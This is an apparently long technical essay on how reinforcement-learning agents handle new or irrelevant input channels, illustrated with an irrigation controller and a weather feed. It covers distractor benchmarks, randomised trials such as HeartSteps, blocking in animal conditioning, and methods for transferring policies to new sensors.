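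To test IBD, Liu and colleagues added 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant channels to simulated control tasks, making 12 settings. They trained a standard learning algorithm on the channels that each method selected. In 11 of the 12 settings, the algorithm earned about as much reward with IBD's selection as with a perfect one. The methods differed most on reacher_hard, a task with a simulated arm and six real channels. With 50 irrelevant channels added, the average return was 12 when the learner received every channel, 929 with IBD's selection and 925 with only the real channels. Three passive selectors were given the number of channels to keep, but none of them led to a return above 12. One of the 11 successes is weak evidence for IBD because it came from a hopping task on which every learner scored close to zero, even with a perfect selection.

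Another test reproduced the confounder with a hidden process that could disturb the agent's actions, drive 12 of the distractors, or do both. The process could correlate the actions with those distractors only when it did both. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of selected channels that are real with the share of real channels selected, and equals 1 for a perfect selection.

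| Method | No hidden influence | On actions only | On distractors only | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Multi-step inverse model | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information with actions | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

On one task, selection by mutual information included nearly all 12 confounded distractors. IBD's results hardly changed, because its random actions do not depend on the hidden process.

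A multi-step inverse model, which learns to infer past actions from observations, did better than mutual information but still made serious mistakes. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, it chose four of the six real channels and two distractors, and the return was 28. The two missing channels are a likelier cause of the low return than the two distractors, which Liu and colleagues blame. With 100 distractors on the same task, IBD let in about one of them, and the learner still earned a return of 907.

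For the irrigation controller, IBD has practical drawbacks. Its two batches take 32,000 steps, or about 88 years at one step each morning. If the controller ran one batch in spring and the other in summer, the temperature would also differ between the batches, so the controller would seem to control it. An engineer could avoid this by mixing the two kinds of run throughout the year.

A more basic drawback is that IBD tests only whether the agent can control a channel, so it would drop the rain forecast even under Table A. The benchmark couldn't expose this problem, because its distractors never affect the reward or the real channels. An engineer can safely use IBD only when the channels the agent can't control are worthless to it.

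### An experiment that suits the weather

The owner can't randomise the rain, but it's enough to randomise the watering and check whether its effect depends on the forecast. Each morning the controller notes the forecast, which for now is always right, and tosses a coin to decide whether to water. The owner then compares how much watering helps on dry days with how much it helps on rainy days.

| | Table A | Table B |
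|---|---|---|
| Advantage on dry days | 6 − 0 = +6 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| Advantage on rainy days | 4 − 10 = −6 | 8 − 5 = +3 |
| Difference | 12 | 0 |

Statisticians call the difference an *interaction* between watering and rain. A hail warning has an interaction of zero, as rain does in Table B.

The number of mornings needed depends on how noisy the rewards are. Suppose that they vary around the averages in the tables with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10. Let $p$ be the probability of rain, $q$ the probability that the controller waters and $n$ the number of mornings. The mornings fall into four groups, with expected sizes $npq$, $np(1-q)$, $n(1-p)q$ and $n(1-p)(1-q)$. The variance of a group's average is $\sigma^2$ divided by its size, and the variance of the estimated interaction is the sum of the four:

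$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

A test at the 5 percent level reports an interaction if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the square root of this variance. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that mark, the true interaction $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Solving for $n$ gives

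$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

Under Table A, $\delta$ is 12. With rain on 40 percent of mornings and a fair coin,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 100}{144 \times 0.24 \times 0.25} \approx 91.$$

Three months are therefore enough. But if the forecast were a storm warning that applied on 1 percent of mornings, with the same payoffs, $p(1-p)$ would be 0.0099 and $n$ would be about 2,200, or six years. It would take that long because storms would be rare, with only about 22 in six years.

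An interaction doesn't prove that a channel is relevant to the decision, since rain can make watering less useful without making it the worse choice. To show that skipping is better in the rain, the owner has to test the rainy mornings alone. Watering's advantage on those mornings is −6, half the size of the interaction, and a test with the same significance level and power requires about 218 mornings, 87 of them rainy. The controller can act sooner, because after 91 mornings the chance that its estimate favours watering in the rain is already below 4 percent.

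These numbers include only the same day's reward. If skipping today leaves the soil drier for the next three days, the owner should add up the rewards from all four days. If the noise is independent each day, the sum has four times the variance, and an interaction of the same size takes about a year to find.

Randomisation makes the comparison trustworthy. Suppose Table B is correct, and that mild weather adds 5 to the reward while cold weather subtracts 5, whichever action the owner chooses. Nobody records the temperature, but the owner can feel it, and on rainy mornings waters only when it is cold. The records then show an average reward of 5 + 5 = 10 for skipping in the rain and 8 − 5 = 3 for watering. Watering seems 7 worse than skipping on rainy days when it is really 3 better, so a worthless feed looks valuable. A thousand more mornings of the same habit wouldn't correct the mistake,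 but deciding by coin toss would, because the toss doesn't depend on the temperature.

### Micro-randomised trials and the weather

Mobile health researchers use this design to improve apps. In a *micro-randomised trial*, an app chooses at random, many times for each participant, whether to send a message. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that such a trial measures how a message affects what the person does soon afterwards, and how that effect varies with context, such as the weather.

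HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, has gone through several such trials. The first lasted six weeks and had 44 adult participants (*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, 2019). The app could send a suggestion at each of five times a day. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that uses HeartSteps as its case study, lists weather among the readings the trial collected.

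Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, used data from 37 participants to design a learning algorithm for the next version. Leaving out some details, the algorithm predicts the reward, which is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next half hour, as

$$R = g(s)^\top \alpha + A\, f(s)^\top \beta + \text{noise},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The channels in $g$ predict how much a person will walk anyway. The channels in $f$ predict how much difference a suggestion makes, so their weights $\beta$ are interactions. Only $f$ bears on the choice, because $g$ cancels.

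Liao and colleagues tested each channel separately for both roles at the 5 percent level and also drew on expert knowledge. The number of steps in the previous half hour strongly predicted the number in the next, but it didn't significantly predict the effect of a suggestion, so they put it only in $g$. They put the current temperature only in $g$ too, so if everything else is equal, HeartSteps is as likely to suggest a walk on a freezing afternoon as on a warm one. It uses temperature much as a hail warning is best used, to remove noise from the reward without affecting the decision.

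The evidence for leaving temperature out of $f$ is moderate. Thirty-seven people with five decisions a day for 42 days make 7,770 decisions, and the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.3 at each. For a condition that holds half the time, the sample-size formula gives a detectable interaction of about 0.14 standard deviations. (The interaction in Table A is 1.2.) The true detectable interaction is larger because one person's readings resemble one another and the app couldn't send suggestions at certain times, such as while someone was driving. The trial would probably have revealed a large effect of temperature, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The app also tailored its suggestions to the weather, which may have made their effect vary less with temperature.

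It's also uncertain how well the finding carries over. Gazi and colleagues point out that the first trial took place in Michigan with healthy participants, and the second in Seattle with participants who had high blood pressure. Temperature is also different from rain, which isn't among the inputs that Liao and colleagues selected.

After a trial with 91 participants, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (*Did we personalize?*, 2023) checked which channels the algorithm had really learned to use. The algorithm chose its actions partly at random, so a channel could seem to change a suggestion's effect by chance. To find out how often this would happen, they simulated the trial 500 times with that channel's effect set to zero, rerunning the algorithm each time. They then counted the participants for whom the algorithm consistently favoured suggestions more at one value of the channel than at the other.

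For a measure of how much someone's step count had varied over the past week, the real trial had 39 such participants out of 60, more than any simulation produced. Location also passed, but app engagement didn't, with only 4 such participants out of 43, fewer than the simulations produced by chance. The first trial hadn't measured engagement, and Liao and colleagues had included it because they expected it to matter. The check couldn't cover temperature because the algorithm had no weight that would have let it learn to use temperature.

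*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* describes an app that sends people nudges to walk. Its inputs include weather, but only as recorded at the start of the study. That reading might help the app distinguish people in warm places from people in cold ones, but the app can't use it to respond to changes in the weather from day to day.

### The case for passive data

Experiments reduce reward. Under Table A, a controller that tosses a coin earns 4.6 a morning on average, compared with 5.2 for always watering. The 91-morning trial therefore loses about 55, which the feed would recover in 23 mornings. Under Table B, tossing a coin loses 1.5 a morning, or about 137 over the trial, and the owner learns only that the feed is worthless.

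For a storm warning with the payoffs of Table A, tossing a coin every morning would lose about 6,500 over six years to find a feed worth 0.06 a morning. The feed would take nearly three centuries to make up that loss. The controller should instead toss the coin only when the warning is on. If it already knows that watering gains 6 on ordinary mornings, it still needs only about 22 storms. If storms make no difference, the 22 tosses would lose 66 in total. Observing that many storms would still take six years, though a supplier with customers in several regions could do it much sooner.

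Some experiments are never acceptable. Doctors can't choose drug doses for patients with sepsis at random, so Ma and colleagues designed SEEK, the leading passive method, to work from existing records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overriding a physical machine's actions requires precautions that aren't needed in a simulation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* explains that HeartSteps, a walking app, can't explore freely, partly because people who receive too many messages get used to them or stop using the app.

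Ten years of existing records would contain about 36 storm mornings, more than the experiment needs. But the agent can use them to answer the question only if they meet the same two conditions as the sepsis records. The records of the owner who watered by feel omit something that influenced both the action and the reward, and those of a controller that always watered include no skipped mornings for comparison.

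Accidents sometimes vary the agent's actions in ways its habits don't. If the pump failed on 30 mornings for reasons unrelated to the weather or the crop, those mornings are as informative as mornings skipped at random. Economists and statisticians call such an outside influence on the action an *instrument*, and the survey lists instruments among the tools researchers now use when records have hidden confounders.

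Learning from records also tends to favour the existing policy. According to the survey, a central principle of such methods is caution about actions that rarely appear in the data. A program may assign these actions a low value or keep its policy close to the old one. This protects the crop from actions whose effects are poorly known. But if the records contain hardly any mornings without watering, a cautious program will keep watering on rainy days, and the forecast will seem useless.

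The best records come from a partly random policy. The second version of HeartSteps favoured whichever action seemed better but, as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, kept the probability of a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8. Because the app recorded these probabilities, analysts can correct for them later. If the irrigation controller skips watering one morning in ten at random, an analyst can estimate the return from skipping in the rain by giving each rainy morning on which it skipped a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. To estimate the return from watering in the rain, the analyst gives each rainy morning on which it watered a weight of 1/0.9.

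With $q$ at 0.9, the sample-size formula gives 252 mornings under Table A instead of 91. The owner loses less in total from the random skips, about 30 instead of 55, but waits 161 mornings longer for a feed worth 2.4 a morning and so forgoes about 386. A short trial with a fair coin is therefore better for a promising feed that has just arrived.

The occasional random skips are most useful if the controller has been making them all along. It doesn't need to have received the forecast on those mornings. If the supplier has kept an archive, the owner can match old forecasts to the controller's past decisions by date and test the feed before paying for it.

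## What irrelevant channels cost a learner and whether filtering pays

Testing every channel in a weather feed takes time, which the owner could save if useless channels did little harm. Researchers disagree about how much harm these channels do. Liu and colleagues found that 50 distractors could ruin an otherwise successful learner, and Grooten and colleagues found that noise did the same in their largest task. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader set of experiments, in which ordinary deep reinforcement learning mostly worked without a filter.

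### How the data needed grows with the number of channels

In theory, filtering helps, at least for a learner that treats every combination of readings as a separate state. Ten channels with five possible readings each produce nearly 10 million combinations, and twenty produce about 95 trillion. If only two of the channels matter, the learner needs to distinguish just 25 combinations.

Efroni and colleagues proved in 2022 that a learner can avoid most of this cost even if nobody tells it which channels matter. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm, ExoRL, finds a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of episodes it needs is at most of order

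$$A\,S^{3k}H^2\,(S^k+H^2)\,k^3\,\log\!\Big(\frac{dSAH}{\delta}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\eta^2}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels, $S$ the number of possible readings per channel, $k$ an upper limit on how many channels matter, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode.

The total number of channels appears only inside the logarithm. With two actions, 30-day episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, going from ten channels to twenty raises the bound by about 6 percent, while raising $k$ from two to three multiplies it by more than 450. If an engineer isn't sure how many channels matter, a generous guess at $k$ therefore raises the bound far more than a few extra useless channels would.

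The guarantee holds only if the useless channels evolve independently of the actions and of the channels that matter, and never affect the reward. A rain forecast that affects the reward has to count among the $k$. The engineer must also supply $\eta$, a lower limit on how reliably the agent can reach each reachable combination of relevant readings when it uses the best policy for reaching it. The agent must also learn in separate episodes with a fresh start each time, which a field doesn't offer.

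The bound is also enormous. With two relevant channels out of ten, and $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ both 0.1, it exceeds 400 trillion episodes before any constant factor. Since it covers the worst case, a real learner might need far fewer. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the number of episodes needed grows, but not for estimating how many mornings the owner would have to wait.

Some channels respond to the agent only in states that are hard to reach, so an agent that tests each channel before it starts learning may miss them. A runoff gauge, for example, responds to watering only when the soil is saturated, and a controller that waters at random may seldom saturate it. ExoRL therefore explores and selects channels together. It builds a small collection of policies that between them reach every combination of relevant readings about as reliably as possible, and it looks for the smallest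 set of channels those policies need. Reading a useless channel never makes a relevant combination easier to reach, so the smallest sufficient set contains no useless channels. When the algorithm uses estimated rather than exact probabilities, it adds a penalty for each channel to get the same result.

A cruder method is to learn a separate policy from every set of up to $k$ channels and keep the best. With 500 channels and $k = 2$, nearly 125,000 pairs would each need their own trial. ExoRL avoids the extra trials, but it still needs the computation to search through all the sets.

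Discarding exogenous channels that matter can also increase the data needed. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers problems such as stocking a shop, where customers' demand is beyond the agent's control but determines how much to order. An agent that can see past demand can replay it to see how other orders would have turned out. If demand is independent from one period to the next, replaying it reduces the data needed by a factor of about $\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ measures the complexity of the exogenous part. An engineer who knows how the soil absorbs and loses water could similarly use rain records to test watering policies on past summers.

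### A large comparison of learned filters

These bounds apply to learners that use tables. Neural networks can generalise across readings, so experiments are needed to find out how well they tolerate useless channels. Luo and colleagues tested five methods that train an encoder to filter its input. The encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its code. Their *metric loss* pushes the distance between two codes towards an estimate, similar to the bisimulation metric, of how differently the two situations behave.

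An exact bisimulation metric would be a perfect filter. Two observations that differ only in noise lead to the same immediate rewards and have the same prospects, so the distance between them is zero. But the exact metric is too hard to compute, so the five methods approximate versions of it that depend on the agent's current policy. Luo and colleagues show that these versions can fail even when the policy is optimal. If two actions have the same value but different immediate rewards, an optimal policy may choose between them according to a useless channel. Observations that differ only in that channel then lead to different immediate rewards, so the distance between them isn't zero.

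The comparison included two baselines with no metric loss. SAC, a widely used learning algorithm, trains its encoder only on the task. DeepMDP adds two losses to SAC, one for predicting the reward and one for *self-prediction*, or predicting the next code from the current code and the action.

The experiments covered 370 combinations of task and noise in simulated control problems. In 20 tasks the agent received numerical readings, and in 14 it received images:

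| Input | Tasks | Kinds or levels of noise | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings plus noise channels | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Readings mixed with noise | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Images, same noise distribution in training and testing | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Images, new backgrounds in testing | 14 | 4 | 56 |

A high return doesn't prove that an encoder has removed the noise, because the rest of the network might do that. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured a *denoising factor*. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average distance between the codes of two observations with the same relevant state but different noise, and $D_{\text{any}}$ the average distance between the codes of two observations picked independently from the agent's experience. Then

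$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{D_{\text{any}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{any}} + D_{\text{same}}}.$$

If changing only the noise moves the code by 1 on average, and two independent observations have codes 3 apart, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores the noise scores 1, and one that keeps only the noise scores about 0.

### Baselines, normalisation and mixed signals

Luo and colleagues conclude that adding noise channels makes the tasks only slightly harder. Averaging their results over the 20 tasks gives the following returns, out of a maximum of 1,000:

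| Method | 2 noise channels | 128 noise channels |
|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 821 | 846 |
| DBC-normed | 663 | 651 |
| DeepMDP | 668 | 613 |
| SAC | 701 | 568 |
| MICo | 628 | 530 |
| RAP | 559 | 496 |
| DBC | 446 | 328 |

SAC, with no filter, did better than three of the five metric-learning methods at both noise levels. It still lost about a fifth of its return on average, but the loss varied by task, so an engineer who relied on the average could underestimate the loss on a particular task. SAC's return fell from 935 to 459 on the finger turn_easy task, but only from 681 to 643 on walker run.

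The size of the noise mattered as well as the number of channels. With 32 noise channels, SAC's return on a sparse-reward version of cartpole was 824 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, and zero when it had a standard deviation of 8. Engineers can avoid much of that harm by rescaling each channel before training, since SAC's return was still 753 at a standard deviation of 1.

SimSR did best in most of the tasks with numerical readings, but probably not because of its metric loss. It also uses self-prediction, and it performed worse without it. It also normalises its codes by scaling each one to the same length. When Luo and colleagues added *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers in each code to a standard average and spread, to the other methods, most of them improved. On six tasks with strong noise, DeepMDP's average return rose from 364 to 790, slightly above the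 original SimSR's 776. SAC's rose from 435 to 546.

To isolate the effect of the metric loss, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder on data a SAC agent collected, without letting that encoder influence the agent. When trained on the metric loss alone, the encoder removed some noise, but less than one trained on self-prediction. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't raise the denoising factor.

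RAP had the best results on most of the image tasks, but this is weak evidence that metric learning helps. Luo and colleagues kept RAP's published settings, and they note that one of these almost disables its metric learning.

SAC and DeepMDP also performed well on images, where the background made up between 93 and 99.7 percent of the pixels. Grey video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier work, were hardly more difficult for them than a plain background. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest. All the methods performed poorly when they were trained with a single still picture as the background and tested with a different one. A background that never changes does no harm during training, so the learner isn't trained to ignore it.

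The learners had much more trouble when noise was mixed into the readings than when it was added as separate channels. Luo and colleagues mixed it in by multiplying the whole list of readings by a random matrix, so that every input became a blend of useful and useless readings. Suppose one instrument reports soil moisture plus an unrelated quantity, and another reports soil moisture minus that quantity. Averaging the two gives the soil moisture, but a filter that drops either instrument makes it impossible to recover. In these tests every method's return fell considerably as the noise grew, though DeepMDP and SimSR held up better than the rest.

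Real instruments can blend signals too. If a cheap moisture probe's readings drift with soil temperature, a thermometer with no other use becomes worth keeping, because the controller can use it to correct the probe.

### Why distractors were ruinous elsewhere

Liu et al. and Luo et al. both trained SAC on reacher_hard, the simulated arm task with six real channels, and got very different results.

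| | Liu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Useless channels | 50, over half of them imitating real ones | 64, all independent random noise |
| Training steps | 300,000 | About 2 million |
| Network | Two hidden layers | A three-layer encoder before the usual networks |
| Return | 12 | 904 |

Too many things differ for the comparison to show which one was responsible, but other results give some indication.

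Liu and colleagues emphasise the ratio of useless channels to useful ones. Return collapsed when there were about three or four useless channels for each useful one. That meant 24 useless channels on the arm task, 50 on a task with 17 useful channels and 100 on a task with 24 useful channels. They also fitted a curve to 13 results from three tasks. On that curve, once useless channels outnumber useful ones, doubling the ratio reduces the return to about 31 percent of its previous level.

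The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because it was higher in the successful run on the arm task than in the failed one. In experiments by Grooten and colleagues, too, nine noise channels for every real one were enough to make SAC fail on Humanoid, but on three smaller tasks SAC fell far behind the filtered version only at about nineteen to one. At nine to one, Humanoid has nearly 3,400 useless channels, while HalfCheetah, one of the smaller tasks, has only 153.

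How closely a distractor resembles a real signal probably matters too. Independent noise has no pattern over time, so its effects tend to average out. Liu and colleagues built most of their distractors to match the scale and rhythm of real channels, and made others drift steadily through each episode, as rewards often do. Their smallest set contained neither type, so the larger sets differed from it in the kind of distractor as well as the number. Better evidence comes from the HalfCheetah test by Grooten and colleagues, in which noise that matched the real inputs did more harm than ordinary noise.

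Too little training is another likely cause. On the arm task, SAC reached a return of 925 in 300,000 steps when it received only the real channels, but the same amount of training was not enough once distractors were added. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to limited capacity and training, and accept that a large enough network could learn to ignore the distractors.

The choice of algorithm mattered in one of the two tasks used to compare SAC with TD3. With 100 distractors on walker_walk, SAC scored 414 and TD3 scored 142. On cheetah_run both did badly, scoring 63 and 67 respectively.

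The pessimistic results are more relevant to the irrigation controller. Temperature, pressure and humidity change gradually and follow the seasons, so they resemble soil moisture more than they resemble random noise. A controller that makes one decision a day also won't have time to learn to ignore many useless channels, unless the engineer can train it in a simulator.

### When leaving a channel out is worth the risk

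Any filter risks discarding a channel that matters. Suppose the controller uses a table, and a channel with five possible readings lengthens its learning from 100 mornings to 500. If the controller loses 1 a morning while it learns, connecting the channel adds 400 to its losses. If the channel turns out to be as good as the perfect forecast in Table A, ignoring it would lose 2.4 a morning, or 8,760 over ten years. The owner should leave it out only if the chance that the channel is that good is below about 5 percent.

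A second channel of the same size would lengthen learning from 500 mornings to 2,500, and connecting it would be worthwhile only if its chance of being that valuable were above 23 percent. With a third, learning would take longer than the ten years. A neural network's learning time should rise less steeply, but the same reasoning applies. It is worth connecting one promising forecast without a filter, but not a feed of several hundred unexplained channels.

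### What distractor benchmarks leave out

The experiments with distractors add useless channels to a task that the learner could already do, so they mostly don't measure what the owner wants to know, which is whether a learner would notice that a new channel is useful. A rule that rejected every added channel would get a perfect score in these experiments, but it would also reject useful channels such as the rain forecast.

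The denoising factor can also fail to detect the loss of useful information. Suppose an encoder keeps soil moisture but drops both the noise and a valuable rain forecast. Changing the noise doesn't change its code, so $D_{\text{same}}$ is zero and the factor is 1, the same as for an encoder that keeps everything useful.

Liu and colleagues tested whether their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, misses real channels. On the main benchmark, it found 95 percent of them on average. But the method measures only how much readings change from step to step, so they added six channels whose average level depended on the agent's actions but whose step-to-step changes did not. The method missed nearly all of these on two tasks and all of them on a third. With a second test that compared average levels, it found them all.

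The experiments with Grooten and colleagues' shuffled inputs and Diuk and colleagues' LEGO robot are closer to the owner's question, because the learners had to find useful channels. But neither tested an agent that kept its old readings and gained a useful new one.

A benchmark for the owner's problem could use a task that an agent can do fairly well without one of its useful channels. The designers would then add that channel along with several useless ones, including some that predict the reward, such as a hail warning. Under Table A, the forecast is worth 2.4 a morning, so the score would be the share of that gain the learner achieved and the number of mornings it took.

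## Adding a channel to an agent that has already been trained

By the time the weather feed is added, the irrigation controller has spent months learning to water from its soil probe alone. The owner could erase what it has learned and retrain it with both inputs, but it would then repeat its early mistakes on a live crop. Attaching the feed to the trained controller avoids this, but the controller's existing knowledge and habits can stop it from learning that the feed is useful.

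### Connecting the feed without changing behaviour

An engineer can attach a channel safely by giving it a weight of zero. If the controller estimates the value of each action $a$ as a weighted sum of its inputs, the new estimate is

$$Q(m,w,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(m,a) + u_a w, \qquad u_a = 0 \text{ at first.}$$

On the first morning every estimate is the same as before, so the controller acts as it would have without the feed. The feed's weight $u_a$ can still grow, because after an error $\delta$ the learner changes it by $\alpha\delta w$, whatever its current value. But many training schedules shrink the step size $\alpha$ as learning proceeds. If $\alpha$ has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, the weight will grow a hundred times more slowly than it would have at the start, so the engineer should give the new channel its own step size.

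The same trick works in a neural network if the engineer connects the feed to hidden units already in use. It fails if the engineer adds new hidden units for the feed and sets both their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Training changes each set of weights in proportion to the other, so both stay at zero. Making the incoming weights random and the outgoing weights zero avoids this problem and still leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged.

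A trained network may also have lost some of its capacity to learn, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. One cause is dead units. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training has pushed that input below zero for every observation the agent meets, the unit always outputs zero and errors can't change its weights. If a new channel is then connected to the unit with a weight of zero, that weight stays at zero and the channel has no effect on the unit.

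Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained deep networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession. With ordinary training, the networks got worse at learning new tasks until they were about as accurate as a linear model. The researchers' remedy is to keep resetting a very small share of the least useful units. A controller that has learned one field and gains one feed has probably lost much less of its ability to learn, but it can still lose some because the targets of reinforcement learning shift as the agent's own estimates improve.

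### An old policy that never tries the alternative

Even a controller with all its capacity intact learns only from the actions it takes. Suppose that skipping in the rain earns 9 instead of the 10 in Table A. Before the feed was added, the controller tried both actions and found that watering earned 5.2 on average and skipping earned 3.6 (0.4 × 9), so it now waters every morning.

With a perfect forecast connected, the controller soon learns that watering earns 6 on dry days and 4 on rainy ones. It never skips watering, so its estimate for skipping stays at 3.6 in any weather. Since 4 is more than 3.6, it keeps watering in the rain, each time earning 5 less than it would by skipping. The controller therefore gains none of the 2 a morning that the feed is worth, although it has correctly learned everything its own behaviour could reveal. With the original payoff of 10, the estimate for skipping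 would be 4, equal to that for watering in the rain, and whether the controller ever tried skipping would depend on luck. Randomising the watering for a while, as in the 91-morning trial, removes that dependence.

Experiments on sudden changes in a task show the same weakness. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes a small grid world where stepping on lava brought a penalty and ended the run. After 10 million steps of training, the lava became safe, which opened a shortcut to the goal. The agents couldn't see the change and had to step on the lava to discover it. Agents using some exploration algorithms found the shortcut and did better than before, but agents using others never found it.

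In another of these tasks, a door that used to open with the yellow key came to need the blue one. Performance often dropped sharply, which gave the agents errors to learn from. These tasks changed the rules rather than the agent's inputs, but a useful new feed resembles the safe lava. Its arrival doesn't hurt performance, so the agent has no errors to prompt a change in what it does.

### Blocking

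An agent's existing predictions can also keep it from learning about a new channel. Psychologists found this effect in animals. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained rats to press a bar for food, then presented a cue, either a noise or a light, for three minutes before giving them a brief electric shock. Rats that have learned to expect the shock press less during the cue. The suppression ratio is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. The ratio is 0.50 if the cue has no effect and 0 if the rats stop pressing.

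At the end, the rats were tested with the light alone:

| Training | Median suppression ratio |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |

The first two groups had the same experience of the light, but the rats that already expected the shock from the noise learned nothing measurable about the light. They reacted to it like rats for which the light had never preceded a shock. Kamin called this *blocking*, and it also occurred when the light and noise swapped roles.

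The standard explanation is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big).$$

Here $V$ is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, $\Delta V$ is its change on a trial, and $\lambda$ is the maximum strength the outcome can support. The learning rates for the cue and the outcome are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The sum covers every cue present, so they all share one error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes how this accounts for blocking. If one cue already predicts the outcome, little error is left for learning about the others. For cues that are either present or absent, the same rule adjusts the weights of a learner that predicts with a weighted sum.

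Let $\lambda$ be 1 and $\alpha\beta$ be 0.2 for both cues. Each trial with the noise alone removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after 16 trials the noise has a strength of $1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.972$. When the light is added, the remaining error is only 0.028, and the two cues share it equally. After eight trials with both cues, the light has a strength of 0.014. It would have reached 0.49 in eight trials if the rats had been trained with both cues from the start. More trials with both cues would add almost nothing, because the light can't gain more than half of 0.028. Kamin found that blocking remained complete when rats had many more of these trials.

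An animal can notice a blocked cue. When the light first appeared alongside the noise, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, which suggests that they were paying attention to the light, contrary to what Kamin first suspected. When the combination signalled that no shock would come, one trial raised the ratio to 0.31, compared with 0.02 for rats that heard the noise alone without a shock. In the model, an expected shock that fails to arrive produces a large error, and part of the resulting change goes to the light. A new channel therefore escapes blocking if it helps predict something the existing channels can't. The rain forecast does so because the soil probe can't predict today's rain.

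A satellite estimate that always agrees with the probe will be blocked almost completely, which does no harm while the probe works. If the probe is noisy, some error remains, and the satellite estimate gains weight to the extent that it reduces that error.

The harm comes later, if the probe fails. Suppose the two instruments have the strengths just calculated for the noise and the light, and the probe starts to read zero. The controller's predictions then depend on a satellite weight of 0.014. The weight will grow because there are errors again, but at these learning rates removing nine-tenths of the error takes ten mornings, and longer with noisy rewards and a smaller step size. The rats were no quicker to switch. The light stayed blocked even after they learned that the noise no longer predicted a shock.

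An engineer can prevent this by hiding the probe's reading on some training steps, so the controller has to predict from the satellite data alone.

### Replacing one set of sensors with another

Supervised learning has a more direct remedy for instruments that wear out. In 2017, Hou, Zhang and Zhou studied "feature-evolvable streams", in which old inputs vanish and new ones appear, with a short overlap when both are available. During the overlap, the learner fits a linear formula that reconstructs the old readings from the new ones. Once the old instruments stop, it runs two predictors, the old model with reconstructed readings and a new model trained on the new readings. It combines their predictions, and each predictor's weight shrinks exponentially as its losses accumulate.

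If each day's loss lies between 0 and 1, the total over $T$ days exceeds that of the better predictor by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln 2}.$$

Over 1,000 days, that is about 19, or less than 0.02 a day. An owner who fitted such a formula while both the probe and the satellite were working could lose the probe and still irrigate normally the next morning.

The guarantee assumes that the learner finds out the right answer every day, whatever it predicted. A controller finds out only the reward for the action it took, so it could use this method to compare two ways of predicting soil moisture, but not two ways of watering.

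Two papers from autumn 2026 move a trained policy to new sensors in reinforcement learning. Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Undo*, assume that some function $U$, the *undo map*, turns the new readings back into the old ones exactly. They don't need a period with both sets of sensors, because they use the fact that the same actions have the same effects under either. Their algorithm works as follows:

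1. It chooses a fixed sequence of actions and plays it repeatedly with the old sensors, usually in a simulator, without reacting to anything.
2. It plays the same sequence a few times with the new sensors.
3. It adjusts $U$ until the converted new readings have the same average as the old readings at every step and, in some tasks, the same spread.
4. After many such sequences, it runs the old policy on the converted readings.

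The new task never supplies rewards. In one group of tests, simulated bodies learned to move, and then ten new readings replaced each original reading $x_i$. Reading $j$ was $w_j x_i + c_j$, where the ten weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and the ten offsets $c_j$ add up to 0. For example, with three readings instead of ten, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and offsets of 1, −2 and 1, a moisture level of 20 might appear as 11, 4 and 5. Adding these readings recovers the original 20.

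Agents that learned from scratch did badly, although these inputs were missing no information. The undo map restored good performance with far less experience. It also did better than training the old policy further on the new readings, even though that method had access to rewards.

Mahajan and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the converted policy can lose when the map is linear and the best action values are weighted sums of the old features. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is at most of order

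$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{n\,\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sqrt{d_T + 2\log\frac{3d_S}{\delta}},$$

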